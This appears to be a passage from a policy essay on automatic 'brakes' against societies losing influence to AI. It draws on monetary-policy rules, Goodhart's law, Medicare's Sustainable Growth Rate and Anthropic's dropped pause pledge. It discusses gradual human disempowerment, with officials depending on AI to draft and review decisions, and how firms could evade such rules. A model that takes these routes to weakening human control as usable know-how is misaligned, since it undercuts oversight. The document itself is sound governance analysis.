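By the time the government chooses p, people have already chosen x, so the government considers only the first part. The best plan takes account of both parts. Friedman's case for rules rested on ignorance about the timing and size of policy effects, but Kydland and Prescott's argument holds even for a government that knows both.

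The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a brake would prevent damage worth 6. Applying it costs 3 if firms have kept people who can work without AI, and 10 if they haven't. Keeping those people costs 1. If firms are certain that the brake will be applied, they keep them, and society gains 6 − 3 − 1 = 2. But if each firm expects the others to let these workers go, it also expects the government to abandon the brake, since applying it would cost 10 and prevent damage of only 6. Firms then let the workers go, the government abandons the brake, and society loses 6.

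A rule helps only if people believe it will be followed. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* notes that a rule can prescribe one policy for all circumstances or different responses to different circumstances, so a trigger can bind a government as firmly as a flat ban. Many countries instead delegated monetary policy decisions by reforming their central banks from the early 1990s. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper for their Nobel prize, traces those reforms to the pair's research and says they were arguably an important reason for the low and stable inflation that followed.

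### When the indicator becomes a target

Even a brake that stays in force can fail if people manipulate the indicator that triggers it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), central banks in several countries had adopted monetary measures as targets, and in most cases the relationship between those measures and inflation then broke down. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that when a measure becomes a target, it is no longer a good measure.

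El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing a measure too far does nothing for the real goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If the gap is occasionally very large, hard optimisation tends to select those cases, which makes harm more likely.

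A minimum rate for overriding AI would be an example of the strong version. The improved benefits system in the earlier example gets 2% of claims wrong. Caseworkers override 1.6% of its recommendations, so 0.4% of final decisions are wrong. If the law then requires an override rate of 5%, they have to reject another 3.4% of recommendations that were correct. The indicator then shows that human influence has tripled, but 3.8% of decisions are wrong, more than if nobody had checked the AI.

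Planted errors are harder to game, as long as caseworkers can't recognise them and an outside body plants them. The body should also change them often. Goodhart's law is a stronger objection to measures that firms report about themselves, such as how many jobs AI has displaced.

### Medicare's Sustainable Growth Rate

The United States had an automatic brake on medical spending for 18 years, and Congress overrode it in most of those years. Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays doctors according to a fee schedule that limits the price of each service but not the number of services. In 1997 Congress therefore adopted the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR), which lowered future fees if total spending exceeded a target.

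According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System*, Medicare's spending target grew with doctors' fees, the number of patients in traditional Medicare, real GDP per person, and changes in the law. Each year's fee change started from the rise in doctors' costs. An adjustment then raised or lowered it according to how far spending was from the target, both in the previous year and in total since April 1996. The adjustment could not go below −7% or above 3%.

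At first the economy grew so fast that the formula's target rose ahead of spending, and in 2000 and 2001 fees went up by more than twice as much as doctors' costs. Then economic growth slowed and spending rose faster. The formula cut fees by 4.8% in 2002, and Congress blocked every later cut.

| Period | Fee change under the formula | Actual fee change |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | −4.8% | −4.8% |
| 2003 | −4.4% | +1.4% |
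| 2005 | −3.3% | +1.5% |
| 2007 | −5.0% | 0% |
| January to June 2008 | −10.1% | +0.5% |
| January and February 2010 | −21.3% | 0% |
| 2013 | −26.5% | 0% |
| January to March 2014 | −20.1% | +0.5% |

In *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015), the Congressional Research Service counts 17 laws that overrode the cuts between 2003 and April 2014. Some of the overrides lasted only a month. Three times in 2010, an override expired before Congress passed the next one, and in June Congress had to restore the fees retroactively.

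Each override made the next cut larger. Fees stayed up while the spending target stayed the same, so the excess kept growing. From the end of 2006, each override also required the following year's fees to be calculated as if it had never happened. If a formula calls for a 5% cut every year and Congress freezes fees for four years, returning to the formula's path takes a single cut of 18.5%. The brake's first cuts were tolerable, but it now required cuts of more than a fifth, which made another override almost certain. Brookings' *Three cheers for logrolling* (2015) reports that most observers understood the cuts would never happen.

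Repeal was difficult because official budget forecasts had to assume that the cuts would take place, so abolishing the cuts counted as new spending. The estimated cost of freezing fees for ten years fell from $273 billion in July 2012 to $138 billion in February 2013, mainly because spending on doctors had slowed. In March 2015 the House Ways and Means Committee Democrats' *Repealing and Replacing the SGR* put spending on short-term overrides since 2003 at nearly $170 billion. The Senate passed the repeal in April by 92 votes to 8, just before a 21% cut was due, according to the American Medical Association's *Medicare payment formula bites the dust*. President Obama signed it on 16 April, as the Congressional Research Service's summary of the Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act (2015) records.

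The SGR specified its response as exactly as the Swiss levy did, so precision alone does not make a rule last. The levy returned most of its revenue, whereas the SGR imposed cuts on a well-organised profession. The cuts applied equally to all doctors, so a doctor who ordered fewer tests lost income and still faced the same cut as everyone else. A brake on AI would have the same fault if it tightened for a whole industry regardless of what each firm did. The law should also prevent skipped steps from accumulating, for instance by having the brake resume at the next ordinary step after an override.

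The formula may still have had some effect. None of the overrides raised fees by more than 2.2%, and doctors might have won larger increases if they hadn't had to fight cuts every year.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Voluntary brakes are easier to remove. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels at which the company would need stricter safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. This pledge concerned the development of AI models rather than AI integration, but it was the same kind of trigger. Anthropic removed it in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

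Anthropic (2026) explained that the capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

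The other main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while the lead lasts. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse.

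In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the old pledge was already conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent ones. The pledge also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause. They think it is better to be open about this than to keep a promise the company would not follow. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own commitments. They also note that a real pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted others to act.

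Time inconsistency explains part of this. A promise to pause required little sacrifice in 2023, when the thresholds were distant, and much more once models approached them. Anthropic's argument about competitors describes a separate problem, because a law that bound only Anthropic would have made the pledge credible without stopping other companies. Solving both problems requires a rule that binds all the leading companies.

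The less expensive part of the policy did work. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, although it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold. Since February 2026, Anthropic has revised the policy three more times, most recently on 26 May. Frequent revision can be sensible in a fast-moving field, but a policy does little to bind a company that can change the trigger whenever it likes.

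### When the operator is losing influence

Losing influence can also lengthen the total lag, because it weakens the people who have to apply the brake. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still formally make decisions but increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Human review of AI decisions may itself depend on more AI. Officials in that position might not be able to tell whether the index was accurate, or to draft a brake without help from the systems they want to restrict.

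The threshold formula can take this into account. Suppose the total lag is four years while the index is at 100 and grows by a year for every 10 points lost. The threshold T then has to satisfy

T = 60 + 4 × [4 + (100 − T)/10] + 5

which gives about 86 instead of 81. If the brake applies at 86, the lag is already more than five years. The correction is modest because influence in this example fades gradually. If officials could lose control suddenly, for instance when a department dismissed its last independent experts, no adjustment of this kind would be enough.

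One remedy is to make the brake apply unless someone lifts it. Permission to use AI for certain public decisions could expire every two years, and an office could renew it only after showing in a drill that its staff could still do the work without AI. If parliament were too distracted, divided or weak to act, the brake would stay on. This removes most of the decision lag. In the steady example, each year cut from the lag lowers the threshold by 4 points.

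The SGR also applied unless Congress lifted it, and Congress lifted it 17 times. An expiry date is therefore not enough if renewal is easy and popular. Requiring a successful drill for renewal is better than requiring only a vote, because lobbying cannot make untrained staff competent, though it can weaken the drill. The expiry must also be enforceable. If an office can no longer function without its AI system, switching the system off would stop benefit payments or tax collection, which no government would allow. The expiry therefore has to take effect while the office can still work without the system.

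Another remedy is to give the brake to an independent operator, modelled on a central bank, which could apply it without waiting for ministers who face an election or depend on AI revenue. It would need its own experts who could work without AI, a legal right to data and a budget that did not come from taxes on AI. Otherwise its capacity might erode as fast as the government's. An independent operator would also take an important decision away from elected politicians, and so reduce one kind of human influence to protect others. Central banks face that objection too, but their task is narrower and the public can judge their results by the inflation rate.

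It would be safer to let either parliament or the independent body apply the brake alone, but require both to agree to lift it. The brake would then fail only if both failed to act. If each had an independent 40% chance of failing, the chance that both would fail would be 16%. That chance would be higher if both relied on the same AI advisers, so at least one of them should do its own analysis without AI.

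### Competition, evasion and false alarms

A country that applies a brake alone may fall behind. If the brake reduced growth by one percentage point a year, a rival economy that started at the same size and had no brake would be about 10% larger after ten years. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have lost the most influence. They conclude that success depends on international coordination under growing pressure.

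This is a strong objection to a broad brake, especially in military and financial uses, where speed gives a direct advantage. It is much weaker for decisions that countries do not compete over. A court that keeps human judges, or a benefits office that keeps trained caseworkers, gives up some efficiency but does not lose its work to a foreign court or office. A country could act alone on these decisions and wait for an agreement on the others. For traded services, it could apply the rule to all AI used within its borders, whoever supplies it, as bank regulators do with foreign lenders. Its exporters would still be at a disadvantage abroad.

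The more a firm gains from what the brake forbids, the more likely it is to evade it. Suppose a firm saves $50,000 a year for each post in which it lets AI make decisions that the law reserves for people. If inspectors catch 10% of violations each year, the fine has to exceed $500,000 per post to make breaking the rule unprofitable. The firm may also obey only the letter of the law by having one employee sign thousands of AI decisions a day. Inspectors can check for this by planting errors and by comparing the number of decisions with the hours people worked. Both checks are much easier in a tax office than across millions of private firms.

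False alarms cost money even if everyone obeys the brake. Suppose a brake costs 0.5% of GDP a year while it applies, and is applied needlessly for three years once a decade. That averages 0.15% of GDP a year. For a society that considers permanent loss of influence as bad as losing ten years of GDP, the brake is worth this cost if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by at least 0.015 percentage points, or about one in 6,700. A brake that cost ten times as much would have to lower the chance by ten times as much. The result depends on how well the society has valued its influence, but it shows why people who take permanent loss seriously can accept quite a few false alarms.

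GDP also doesn't capture all the harm a needless brake could do. If the brake delayed an AI-discovered treatment by three years, some patients would die waiting, and lifting the brake later would not help them. Limiting AI's role in deciding benefit claims, court cases or laws would not affect medical research, whereas a general tax on AI use would make that research more expensive.
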